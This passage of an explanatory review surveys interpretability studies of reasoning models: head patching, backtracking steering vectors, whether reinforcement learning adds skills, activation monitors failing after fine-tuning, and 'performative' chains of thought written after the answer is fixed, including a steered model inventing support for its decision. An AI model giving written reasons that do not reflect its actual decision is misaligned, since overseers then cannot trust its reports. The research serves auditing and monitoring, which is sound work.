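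For example, if Δ is 4 on the original prompt, −4 on the altered one and 2 after patching, the patch has restored 6/8, or 75%, of the difference. Patching about 3% of the heads restored nearly all of the difference for selecting facts and rules, and roughly 60% to 85% of it for deciding to stop selecting facts. Patching a single head in Llama-3.1-8B restored more than 30% for selecting a rule. The heads that read the facts and rules were in earlier layers, and patching them usually restored much less, probably because many heads carry the same information.

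The researchers also switched off the most important heads for all three decisions, again about 3% of the total. The models' accuracy on individual steps fell to nearly zero, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect. The models still wrote steps in the correct format, so a well-formatted chain is poor evidence that the circuits behind it are working. Some of the drop in accuracy may have come from the method, because setting a head's output to zero can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Scores on a test of general knowledge also fell, though less, so these heads do more than deduction.

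Nguyen and colleagues found good evidence of where a model chooses its next step, but much less of where it represents an overall plan. The same problem can be solved by following one line of deduction to its end or by advancing all lines together, and the worked examples showed the model which to do. Heads that responded to this difference had weaker effects, and the results varied between models.

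The division of labour between layers appears even when a model writes no reasoning steps. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) had four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer true-or-false logic questions without a chain of thought. A typical prompt gives the truth values of A and B, defines C in terms of them and asks for C. The researchers replaced the activations for one part of the prompt at a time with averages. Replacing those for the truth values did the most damage in early layers, those for the definition in middle layers, and those for the question in late layers. The order was the same when the definition came before the truth values.

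They also sorted heads into three roles: marking boundaries between parts of the prompt, gathering information within a part, and going back to fetch facts. In Qwen3-14B, disabling the 64 leading fact-fetching heads cut the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.74 on average, while disabling 64 heads outside the three roles widened it by only 0.04. The roles were less distinct in Llama-3.1-8B, where disabling any of the three groups did about the same damage, and in Mistral-7B, where disabling even random heads did a lot of damage. The study used only questions that a model got right in both versions of a pair, so its results describe successful reasoning and can't explain errors.

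In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for specialised heads across a wider range of skills. They split 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones and labelled each with one of eight functions, such as calculation, inference or recalling a fact. In six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, they used probes to find the heads whose activations best predicted the label. To test whether the models needed these heads, they reduced the heads' output to a thousandth of its normal size. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed close to the model's originals. "Retrieval" means finding information in the prompt, and "recall" means producing it from what the model learned in training.

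| Heads suppressed | Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 84.7 | 83.8 | 75.3 | 53.5 |
| retrieval | 8.2 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 57.6 |
| recall | 75.3 | 38.4 | 71.2 | 30.3 |

In Qwen3-8B, suppressing each set of heads mainly affected that set's own function. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, suppressing the retrieval heads disrupted recall more than suppressing the recall heads did. Some sets failed the test. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, suppressing the calculation heads changed fewer calculations than suppressing random heads. Labels such as "calculation head" are based on what a probe could predict, so they may be a poor guide to what the head does.

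### From one token to a whole chain

Most of these experiments intervene at one chosen token. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, tried to cover a whole chain. They gave 32 simple word problems to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model. In one run the model wrote out its steps, and in the other it answered directly. Both runs included the phrase "The answer is", which gave them a comparable point. For every token in the written chain, they took the output of each head in turn and inserted it into the direct-answer run just after that phrase.

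Patching in one head at a time did not move the output meaningfully towards the one that followed a written chain. The researchers then grouped the chain's tokens by part of speech, picked the three most influential heads for each group, and patched them all in together, which shifted the output substantially. Activations from a different problem's chain had a weaker effect, and random numbers did not reproduce the shift. The heads therefore seem to carry both general information and information specific to the problem.

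With the selected heads switched off, the model solved none of the 32 problems when it wrote out its steps, compared with 21 normally and 12 with an equal number of random heads switched off. But it also solved only 4 without a third set of heads, which the researchers had chosen by their response to meaningless random activations. Much of the damage may therefore come from removing heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. Switching off the selected heads also reduced the number of correct answers on plain sums, which involved no reasoning in words, from 11 to 3.

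Such methods don't extend easily to long chains, partly because they take so much computing time. Testing one token position in a very small model took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor. At that rate, testing every position in a chain of 10,000 tokens would take more than three days, and would measure only the effect on a single point in the output. Measuring how each token affects every later one would take many times longer.

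Patching also needs two runs that match. Nguyen and colleagues could compare runs token by token because they supplied chains of identical length. When a model writes freely, a small change early on can lead to different wording, a different method or a longer chain, and the tenth sentence of one run may have no counterpart in the other. An intervention can also act through the text, because any word it changes becomes part of the model's input at every later step. The experimenter then has to separate the direct effect of the activation from the effects of the text that follows. Dura and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring only the first token of the answer.

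### What holds across models

The best-supported finding is that, within a pass, earlier layers gather and move the relevant information and later layers use it to produce the next token. This order appears in Llama-2 7B, in all five of Nguyen and colleagues' models and in all four of Chen, Yan and colleagues'. The specific result about layer 16 comes from one 32-layer model. The order is only a tendency, since on the four-hop questions final answers became readable before the intermediate ones.

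There is also good evidence that a few heads matter far more than most. Nguyen and colleagues could switch a decision from one option to another by patching only 3% of the heads, whereas Dutta and colleagues had to keep roughly 35% to 55% of them working. These figures are compatible because patching restores only what differs between two nearly identical prompts, while the remaining heads go on doing everything that both prompts require. The 3% couldn't make the decision without the rest of the network. They also aren't a separate reasoning module, since the same heads often help with arithmetic, general knowledge or keeping to a format.

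Other results depend on the particular model or task. Nobody has shown that pretrained models contain a clean iteration head or a neuron for each state, and the Pythia result rests on two models and one layer. The biggest gap is in explaining how the network combines information. Dutta, Nguyen, Dura and their colleagues analysed only attention heads. Chen, Yan and colleagues found when feed-forward blocks matter but not what they compute. Outside models trained on a single kind of puzzle, researchers have only isolated accounts of the operation, such as how one Claude model adds two numbers. In the loan case, an auditor might find the heads that bring the debt ratio and the bank's limit together but still not know how the network compares them or what else enters the comparison.

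All of these models are also much weaker than the strongest ones in use at the end of 2026. The largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has about 30 billion parameters and uses roughly a tenth of them for each token. On Nguyen and colleagues' puzzles, Qwen3-8B got only about 65% of the steps right and Llama-3.1-8B about 50%, so the circuits come from models that often got steps wrong. A more capable model might do the same work differently, or do several of these steps in one forward pass, as GPT-6 Astra seems to do with chains of four or five facts. The experiments also used short chains in a set format, or no chain at all, and none examined a reasoning model as it generated thousands of tokens. The leading developers keep their weights private, so for now only they, or auditors they give white-box access, could check whether the same circuits exist in their models.

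## What changes inside a model that is trained to reason?

Reasoning models write much longer chains than the models examined so far, and in them they check results, express doubt and abandon one approach for another. Developers don't have to script any of this. In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the final answers. A right answer earns a reward *r* of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Each attempt then gets a score relative to the others:

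*A* = (*r* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, *A* is about 1.7 for each right attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely when *A* is positive and less likely when it is negative, without scoring individual steps. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows that, on balance, this still favours anything that is more common in right attempts than in wrong attempts at the same problem. If rechecking a sum tends to lead to right answers, for example, rechecking becomes more frequent.

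Training a model to reason can greatly change the text it writes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied GRPO to Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. Its accuracy on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. The average response doubled in length to about 6,500 tokens, and the word "Wait" appeared 5.7 times per response, up from 0.3.

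Developers trained many open reasoning models by another method, distillation, in which a model learns to imitate chains of thought written by a stronger reasoning model. Much of the early research on the internals of reasoning models used distilled models, so its results may not carry over to models trained by reinforcement learning.

### Turning a behaviour up or down

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, studied models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. They had GPT-4o label passages in the chains with six behaviours: restating the task, deducing, adding knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty and backtracking. In a chain about a riddle whose answer is a map, for example, the sentence "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that *displays* cities" counted as backtracking. Across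 100 tasks, five distilled models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for five ordinary models. The distilled models also spent a larger share of their sentences on backtracking, uncertainty and examples.

For each behaviour the researchers computed a steering vector *u* as a difference of mean activations at one layer:

*u* = (1/|*D*₊|) Σ *ā*ᵢ − (1/|*D*|) Σ *a*ⱼ

*D*₊ is the set of chains that contain the behaviour, and *ā*ᵢ is the average activation over the labelled tokens in chain *i* and the token just before them. The second term is the overall mean for *D*, the set of all 500 chains. The subtraction removes what the chains have in common and leaves what is typical of the behaviour. The researchers rescaled *u* to the length of the mean activation, then chose the layer where it had the most effect on the next token. They excluded early layers where the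 vector mostly encoded particular words.

They tested the vectors for four of the behaviours on 50 new tasks in three distilled models. Adding a vector made its behaviour more frequent, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer, which is good evidence that the directions causally affect the behaviours. However, they measured the share of text that showed each behaviour, so the results don't show whether the answers improved. GPT-4o also mislabelled some passages.

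### A direction that the base model already had

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated where the backtracking direction comes from. They compared one of the distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which DeepSeek made it. They ran both models on the same chains of thought, all written by the distilled model, and computed a backtracking vector from each model's activations. They took these activations from layer 10, 8 to 13 tokens before the distilled model changed course, which is usually around the start of the preceding sentence.

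The vector from the base model triggered backtracking in the distilled model about as well as the distilled model's own vector did, but neither vector triggered it in the base model. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions score close to 0.

The base model therefore already computes a signal that distinguishes passages that come before backtracking, but doesn't use it to do anything that looks like backtracking. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning left this signal largely unchanged and taught later parts of the network to respond to it. However, the base model was reading text that the distilled model had written, so the experiment doesn't establish that the same signal arises when the base model writes its own.

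The vector seems to do more than make the word "wait" more likely. Ward and colleagues tested this by applying the logit lens to the vector and looking at the scores of all tokens containing "wait" or "but". The base model's layer-10 vector didn't noticeably raise these scores. Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at causing backtracking. Other interventions, such as adding the vector for deduction or amplifying the existing activations, had much weaker effects. Random noise increased the use of "wait" somewhat, which suggests that part of the behaviour is a response to any disturbance.

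The direction was also a poor probe for backtracking. It was active through much of the text, sometimes with no backtracking nearby, and some backtracking occurred when it was inactive. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

### Does training add skills or select them?

In a follow-up, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, argue that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. They built a hybrid of a base model and its reasoning counterpart. Both models predict each next token. Where they agree, the hybrid writes that token. Where they disagree, a small sparse autoencoder classifies the reasoning model's activations into one of 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result, and the experimenters add the matching steering vector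 to the base model, which then writes the token. They measured success as

share recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

On three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and only 11% for four distilled ones. The cleanest comparison is between three reasoning models that share the base model Qwen2.5-32B and reach similar accuracy:

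| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH500 | Other competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| R1-Distill-32B | distillation | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| QwQ-32B | distillation-style training, then reinforcement learning | 29% | 14% | 16% |

Steering with randomly chosen kinds of step cut the recovery to 20–28% in the two pairs where this was tested, so the choice of step matters. But on the harder problems, about half of the gap remained even for the 32B model trained by reinforcement learning. The hybrid also uses the reasoning model at every token, so much of the judgement comes from that model.

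For the pair that Ward and colleagues studied, the hybrid recovered essentially nothing. The two results are compatible, because a distilled model can reuse a signal from its base model and still need new mechanisms to act on it, and Ward's vectors didn't work in the base model either. Venhoff and colleagues add that their method may have failed to find the right vectors for distilled models.

Other experiments also favour selection. Zhang, Lu and colleagues let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's top choice wherever the two models' top choices differed. This happened at about 4% of tokens, or roughly 250 times in responses of this length, and recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain by itself. The later substitutions depended on the preceding text, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait"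 couldn't reproduce their benefit.

Base models may have learned these skills from text that closely resembles a reasoning model's output. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, raised the accuracy of the base model Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500 from 42% to 78% by fixing the first two tokens of its response, with "Okay" as the second. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late stage of Olmo's pretraining. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in that data and retrained the model, starting the response with "Chicken" raised accuracy to 37.2%, compared with 2.4% without the edit. So a skill that a model has before reinforcement learning may still come from deliberate training on reasoning.

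The best evidence for new abilities comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues. They trained a small transformer from scratch on a made-up system of rewriting rules, such as turning "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", so they knew exactly what it had seen. The model had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens, and the ordinary step-by-step solutions to the harder problems didn't fit. On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a", that never appeared as single steps in its earlier training.

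The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model solved 57 of 160 circuits whose step-by-step solutions would have exceeded the length limit, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also applied one shortcut correctly on 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never required it. The length limit made these problems hard, so the starting model might have solved them with more room. But the shortcuts were new, and they are a problem for auditors because training rewarded the model for leaving steps out of its text.

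*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) offers internal evidence for the same side, reporting 13 features that showed no link to reasoning early in reinforcement learning but a significant one by the end. This evidence is weaker, because features that seem to represent reasoning often respond to its vocabulary. By contrast, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used one dictionary of features for a small model throughout its training and found that the main changes were in about ten features, mostly related to formatting. Du, Tang and colleagues also took 29 problems that training had apparently taught a related model to solve, and sampled 64 answers to each from the model's base version. The base version solved every problem at least once. Longer training did modestly improve reasoning, raising the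 share of correct answers from 30% to 41% when format was ignored.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates abilities by making a model better at sub-tasks it can already do. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, it will succeed 12% of the time and will probably solve the problem within 16 attempts. The base model could already do each step, but it had almost no chance of getting all 20 right. On current evidence, short training runs on small models mostly select among procedures the model already has, while longer runs can also combine old parts into new procedures when the task requires it. None of these experiments used a model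 with more than 32 billion parameters.

### What a backtracking direction leaves out

An auditor could use these methods to find the backtracking direction in the loan model and strengthen or weaken it. This would show whether the model's decisions depend on backtracking in general, but not what the model reconsidered in a particular application, or why. The direction is an average over hundreds of unrelated tasks, so the subject of each reconsideration has largely cancelled out. Much the same direction could be involved whether the model was reconsidering the debt ratio or the neighbourhood. It is a separate question whether a written "wait" coincides with any real change in the model's belief about the answer.

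Labels on features need similar caution. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested features that were much more active on reasoning than on ordinary text, in sets of 100, in several open models. Between 45% and 90% of them became more active when the researchers inserted a few of the words or phrases most associated with them into ordinary text. Another language model then searched for counterexamples to 248 of the remaining features. It found ordinary passages that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. These tests don't rule out that reasoning is spread over many features at once. But when an auditor finds that a "checking" feature was active, the model may only have written the sort of phrase that accompanies checking.

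### Do tools stay valid after further training?

Developers often update models, and a bank might fine-tune one on its own cases. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models to detect things such as harmful requests and private data, then updated the models without retraining the probes. Storing the weights at lower precision did little harm. Fine-tuning did more, most of all to probes for private data. Depending on the method, 43% to 54% of the probe tests showed a drop of at least 0.05 in AUC (the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one). In about one in seven tests, the AUC fell below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable.

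Newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so the information had usually moved rather than vanished. Duan also repaired the original probes' performance without labelled data, by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the original probe to the result. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, where success meant recovering at least half of the loss or returning to an AUC above 0.70. Another option is a probe that uses an activation's similarity to those of a set of reference examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that standard probes lost 8.1 points after one model was fine-tuned on just 256 examples, while the average loss for similarity-based probes stayed between 0.1 and 1.2 points across that model's updates.

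Neither study tested reinforcement learning for reasoning. It may do less damage, since *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it leaves most weights effectively unchanged. But Duan's experiments also used a lightweight kind of fine-tuning, and it still broke many probes. Du and colleagues found small changes, but this is limited reassurance because they built their dictionary from activations at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning had begun.

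A probe can also stay accurate after training even though the direction it detects now affects behaviour differently. Ward and colleagues found the backtracking direction in both the base model and the distilled model, but strengthening it made only the distilled model backtrack. An auditor who had cleared the direction because it had no effect on the base model's behaviour would have been wrong about the distilled model. Auditors would therefore have to repeat the interventions, as well as check the probes, after each round of training.

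## When does the model settle on its answer?

A reasoning model can keep writing long after it could have given its final answer. If a loan model would already have rejected an application after one sentence of reasoning, later paragraphs about the debt ratio probably didn't produce the rejection. To find when a model settles on its answer, researchers cut off its chain of thought at successive points and estimate the answer it would give at each one.

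### Three ways to date a decision

One way to find when the model settles on its answer is to train a probe on unfinished chains to predict the model's eventual answer, then apply it at each point of a new chain. Another is forced answering, in which the experimenter cuts the chain, marks the reasoning as finished and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The model then has to answer from what it has written so far. A third way is to have a second language model read only the text of the unfinished chain and name the answer, if any, that the first model seems to have reached.

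These methods can give different times because they measure different things. A probe finds information that could be used to predict the answer. Forced answering finds what the model would reply if stopped, though replying takes a little more computation. The reader finds when the text reveals the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes an available answer, which the model gives when asked, from a stable one, which it also gives at every later point.

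### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, applied all three methods to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and to GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science problems. Probes that read one token at a time did little better than chance, so the researchers used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token's activations when combining them. Their reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could reply "N/A", which made it less likely to work out the answer itself.

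On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the first step, and the reader became accurate later. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one option a probability above 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. On the science questions, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved together.

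To put a number on the mismatch, they fitted smooth curves to each method's accuracy over the course of the chain and averaged the difference in slope:

| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

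These figures compare how fast accuracy rises, so a probe that stayed ten points ahead of the reader throughout would score zero. R1's 0.012 means that on hard questions, the answer became readable in its text about as fast as it did inside the network. GPT-OSS still showed a mismatch on the same questions, scoring 0.227, roughly half its figure for recall.

Difficulty also depends on the model. In tests of R1 and four smaller models distilled from it, the probe could generally read the answer to a recall question earlier in larger models, probably because they store more facts. As models improve, they may answer more questions by recall, and more of their written reasoning may come after the answer is available.

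Boppana and colleagues also tested whether phrases such as "wait" coincide with changes in the probe's reading. In 215 of 522 chains that R1 wrote for recall questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These chains contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations or backtracks per step, against 0.045 in the others. They write in the abstract that such passages occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts, but that is too strong a claim for a twofold difference.

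The timing within a chain was less consistent. On recall questions, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a sudden change in the probe's reading as at other times. This did not hold on science questions, and in GPT-OSS the reconsideration tended to come before the change. The results also depended on how many steps were counted. A "wait" is therefore modest evidence that the model had not yet settled on an answer, but poor evidence that its answer changed at that sentence.

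### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answering to look for the single sentence at which a model settles. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded the step confidence *p*ᵢ, the highest probability that the model gives to any first token of an answer after *i* sentences. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

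*i*\* = the value of *i* that maximises *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁

In this invented example, a model writes four sentences about a multiple-choice question, which gives five values of *p*:

| Sentences kept | Likeliest answer | *p*ᵢ | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.30 | |
| 1 | A | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 2 | C | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| 3 | B | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 4 | B | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The boundary is the third sentence. Every chain has a largest rise, so the definition alone doesn't show that models settle suddenly. The evidence for that is that in gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-OSS 120B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest.

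The boundary's position varied mostly with the model family. On mathematics, logic and science problems, Google's Gemma 4 26B often reached the boundary after only 13% to 23% of the chain's tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty mattered a lot, but Scalena and colleagues dropped every problem the model got right without a chain, which probably removed many of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues saw the largest mismatch.

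Scalena and colleagues then corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains for competition mathematics, shifting each chosen number by between 1 and 5. In one condition they cut the chain at the boundary and corrupted numbers in the part that remained. In the other they kept the whole chain and corrupted only numbers after the boundary. The table gives the share of chains that still led to the original answer:

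| Numbers corrupted | Before the boundary, later text removed | After the boundary, whole chain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They conclude that the text after the boundary is "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

### Are the later steps idle?

The corruption test is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Corrupting half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the model was still using that text. It may have copied a corrupted answer from a late sentence, but that sentence would still have affected the result.

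The two conditions differ in the location of the errors and also in what else the model could read. When the experimenters corrupted the early text, they removed the rest, so the model had nothing else to work from, whereas it could still read an intact derivation when the later text was corrupted. A fairer comparison would corrupt the early text and let the model go on reasoning from there.

The researchers also selected only chains that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, so every chain they analysed contained a large rise, though not necessarily in one step. They can't tell from this sample how answers form in chains that helped little or led the model away from the correct answer.

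A more basic problem is that a check that passes leaves the forced answer unchanged, even though it could have caught an error, as when a model recalculates a sum and gets the same total. Most checks pass. *First Try Matters* (2025) calls such passages confirmatory and reports that final accuracy depends largely on whether the first candidate answer was right. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) also finds that most rechecks confirm what the model already had. These findings are evidence that checks seldom correct anything, but they don't show that checks can't do so.

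Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) directly tested whether later reasoning can repair an error in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. At a given point in a chain, they compared π, the probability that the answer is correct if the model stops there, with Φ, the probability that it is correct if the model continues. Stopping rather than continuing changes expected accuracy by π − Φ.

At 90 points where a small distilled model would have answered a mathematics problem correctly, researchers inserted a sentence saying that it had made an error and giving a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately, the model was right only 32.2% of the time. When it could continue reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. The sentence changed the immediate answer in most cases, but the model usually recovered if it kept reasoning. Stopping at once would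 have lowered accuracy by 61 percentage points (π − Φ = 0.322 − 0.936).

Without a planted error, continuing to reason after reaching a correct answer usually made little difference. The researchers sampled four new continuations from each of 379 such points, and in 348 cases all four kept the answer. Average accuracy fell by 3.6 points. Chains that were still unfinished after 2,048 tokens did improve over the next 2,048, by 8.5 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 20 points in a 7-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy among unfinished chains nevertheless fell, because chains for easier problems finished early and dropped out of the average. Such a decline can give the false impression that longer reasoning makes answers worse.

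Other experiments also support a causal role for written steps. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) replaced the activations at a written step with activations for a different fact. In Qwen3-4B, the final answer changed to the predicted alternative in 78.3% of 851 cases, compared with 8.9% to 12.5% when random positions were patched. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that, in nearly all the models tested, the probability of the final answer kept rising as the model processed more of its chain.

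Models don't always settle suddenly. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b find its way through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. When they forced it to choose a move at successive points in its chain of thought, it switched its preferred move 6.0 times on average before settling, typically about halfway through. When they could also find an explicit commitment in the text, it nearly always came after the model had settled, by a median of 523 tokens. But the text still influenced the choice, since the forced move followed reasoning transplanted from another decision. Scalena and colleagues had found abrupt jumps in the same model on mathematics, so the difference probably comes from the task or from how they selected chains.

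### Stopping early

Every extra token costs money, so developers want to know when a model has settled on its answer. With R1, Boppana and colleagues could stop a chain once their probe's confidence reached 95% and use the probe's answer. On recall questions, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On science questions, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. Their abstract reports savings of up to 80% on recall questions and 30% on science questions, presumably at other thresholds.

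Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect when an answer was final. On mathematics problems, a quick-stopping rule saved 39% of gpt-oss-20b's tokens and kept 89% of its accuracy, while a more cautious rule saved 26% and kept 98%. On logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6% of tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%.

Early stopping has little potential to improve accuracy. Zhou and colleagues simulated an ideal rule that used the correct answer to stop each chain at its best point, which gained only 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points. None of the practical rules they tried improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. For an auditor, a model that stops early also differs from one that finishes its chains, because it writes less text to inspect and may stop just before it would have corrected a mistake.

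### Decisions readable before any reasoning

Some decisions are predictable before the model writes its first word of reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool or reply without one. The probes used activations recorded from Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before reasoning began. Across two benchmarks, the best probes had an AUC above 0.90 in all four model-benchmark pairs and above 0.95 in three. Probe accuracy dipped about 5% of the way into the chain and recovered by the end. The early and late predictions matched more than 80% of the time.

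They then steered the models along the average difference between activations before a tool call and activations before other replies. According to the abstract, this flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. In the detailed results, the range at the highest steering strengths was 11% to 79%. Steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none, so the effect wasn't a response to just any disturbance.

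In one example, a user wrote "play baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it wrote that the tool only adjusted the volume, then concluded that the right action was to set the volume to 100. In many of the cases where steering changed the decision, the model's reasoning included invented support for the new one. This is part of the wider question of whether a model's written reasons are true.

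These results are weaker evidence about when the model decided. The experimenters applied the steering while the model read the prompt and throughout its response, so the steering could have acted at any point, including the final choice. An effect from steering applied only before the reasoning began would be much stronger evidence of an early decision.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, acknowledge the same limitation in a similar experiment. They prompted five ordinary models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to reason step by step. Before the chain began, a probe could predict the final yes-or-no answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. On logical deduction, the task where writing steps generally helped accuracy most, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88. Steering along the probe's direction often flipped answers, but had little success in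 the one reasoning model they tried. They think the probe may detect a general concept such as "implausible" rather than the answer itself.

A probe can also predict the answer correctly before the model has decided, by detecting a fact that makes the answer likely, such as a very high debt ratio. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the probe with a separate classifier given only the prompt. Forced answering avoids part of the problem because the model has to give the answer itself.

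*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao et al., 2026) used forced answering on several tasks. After filtering out brief flips, the study found that Qwen3-4B kept the same answer from before the chain began until it ended in 99% of tool choices, 67% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of problems with numerical answers. On average across tasks, the answer changed in 32% of queries, and the model wrote about 760 tokens after the last change. The title therefore fits tool choices much better than numerical problems. But even on harder benchmarks, 32% to 67% of the tokens came after the last change.

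Forecasting, which calls for judgement more than calculation, seems closer to the multiple-choice pattern. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's immediate answer matched the answer it usually gave after reasoning on 67% of test questions. Reasoning mostly made the model more confident in the leading answer, and raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on questions like those in its training.

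### Refusing a harmful request

Refusals are a more consequential case, because developers hope that reasoning gives a model a chance to notice that a request is harmful. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, giving four open reasoning models both harmful requests and harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse. A probe on activations at the first token of reasoning predicted refusal with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. The text of that token alone predicted refusal much less well.

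Ri and colleagues also cut chains at different points and sampled eight final responses from each. If a share *q* of the responses are refusals, their measure of disagreement is 4*q*(1 − *q*), which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all eight agree. After 20% of the reasoning, average disagreement was below 0.2, and they conclude that the outcome rarely changes after that point. Low disagreement alone doesn't prove this, since all eight responses could agree at 20% and then agree on the opposite outcome at 100%. But they also found that between 70% and 97% of requests got the same majority outcome with and without reasoning. Reasoning didn't improve any model on both harmful and harmless requests.

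The reasoning often looked more deliberative than it was. Ri and colleagues had language models label sentences as leaning towards refusal or compliance, then sampled 100 responses from just before and just after each point where the leaning reversed. About 74% of reversals occurred when at least 95% of the responses already had the same outcome. Few reversals had a statistically significant effect, but 87% to 98% of those that did moved the outcome in the direction the text implied.

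### Which sentences change the outcome

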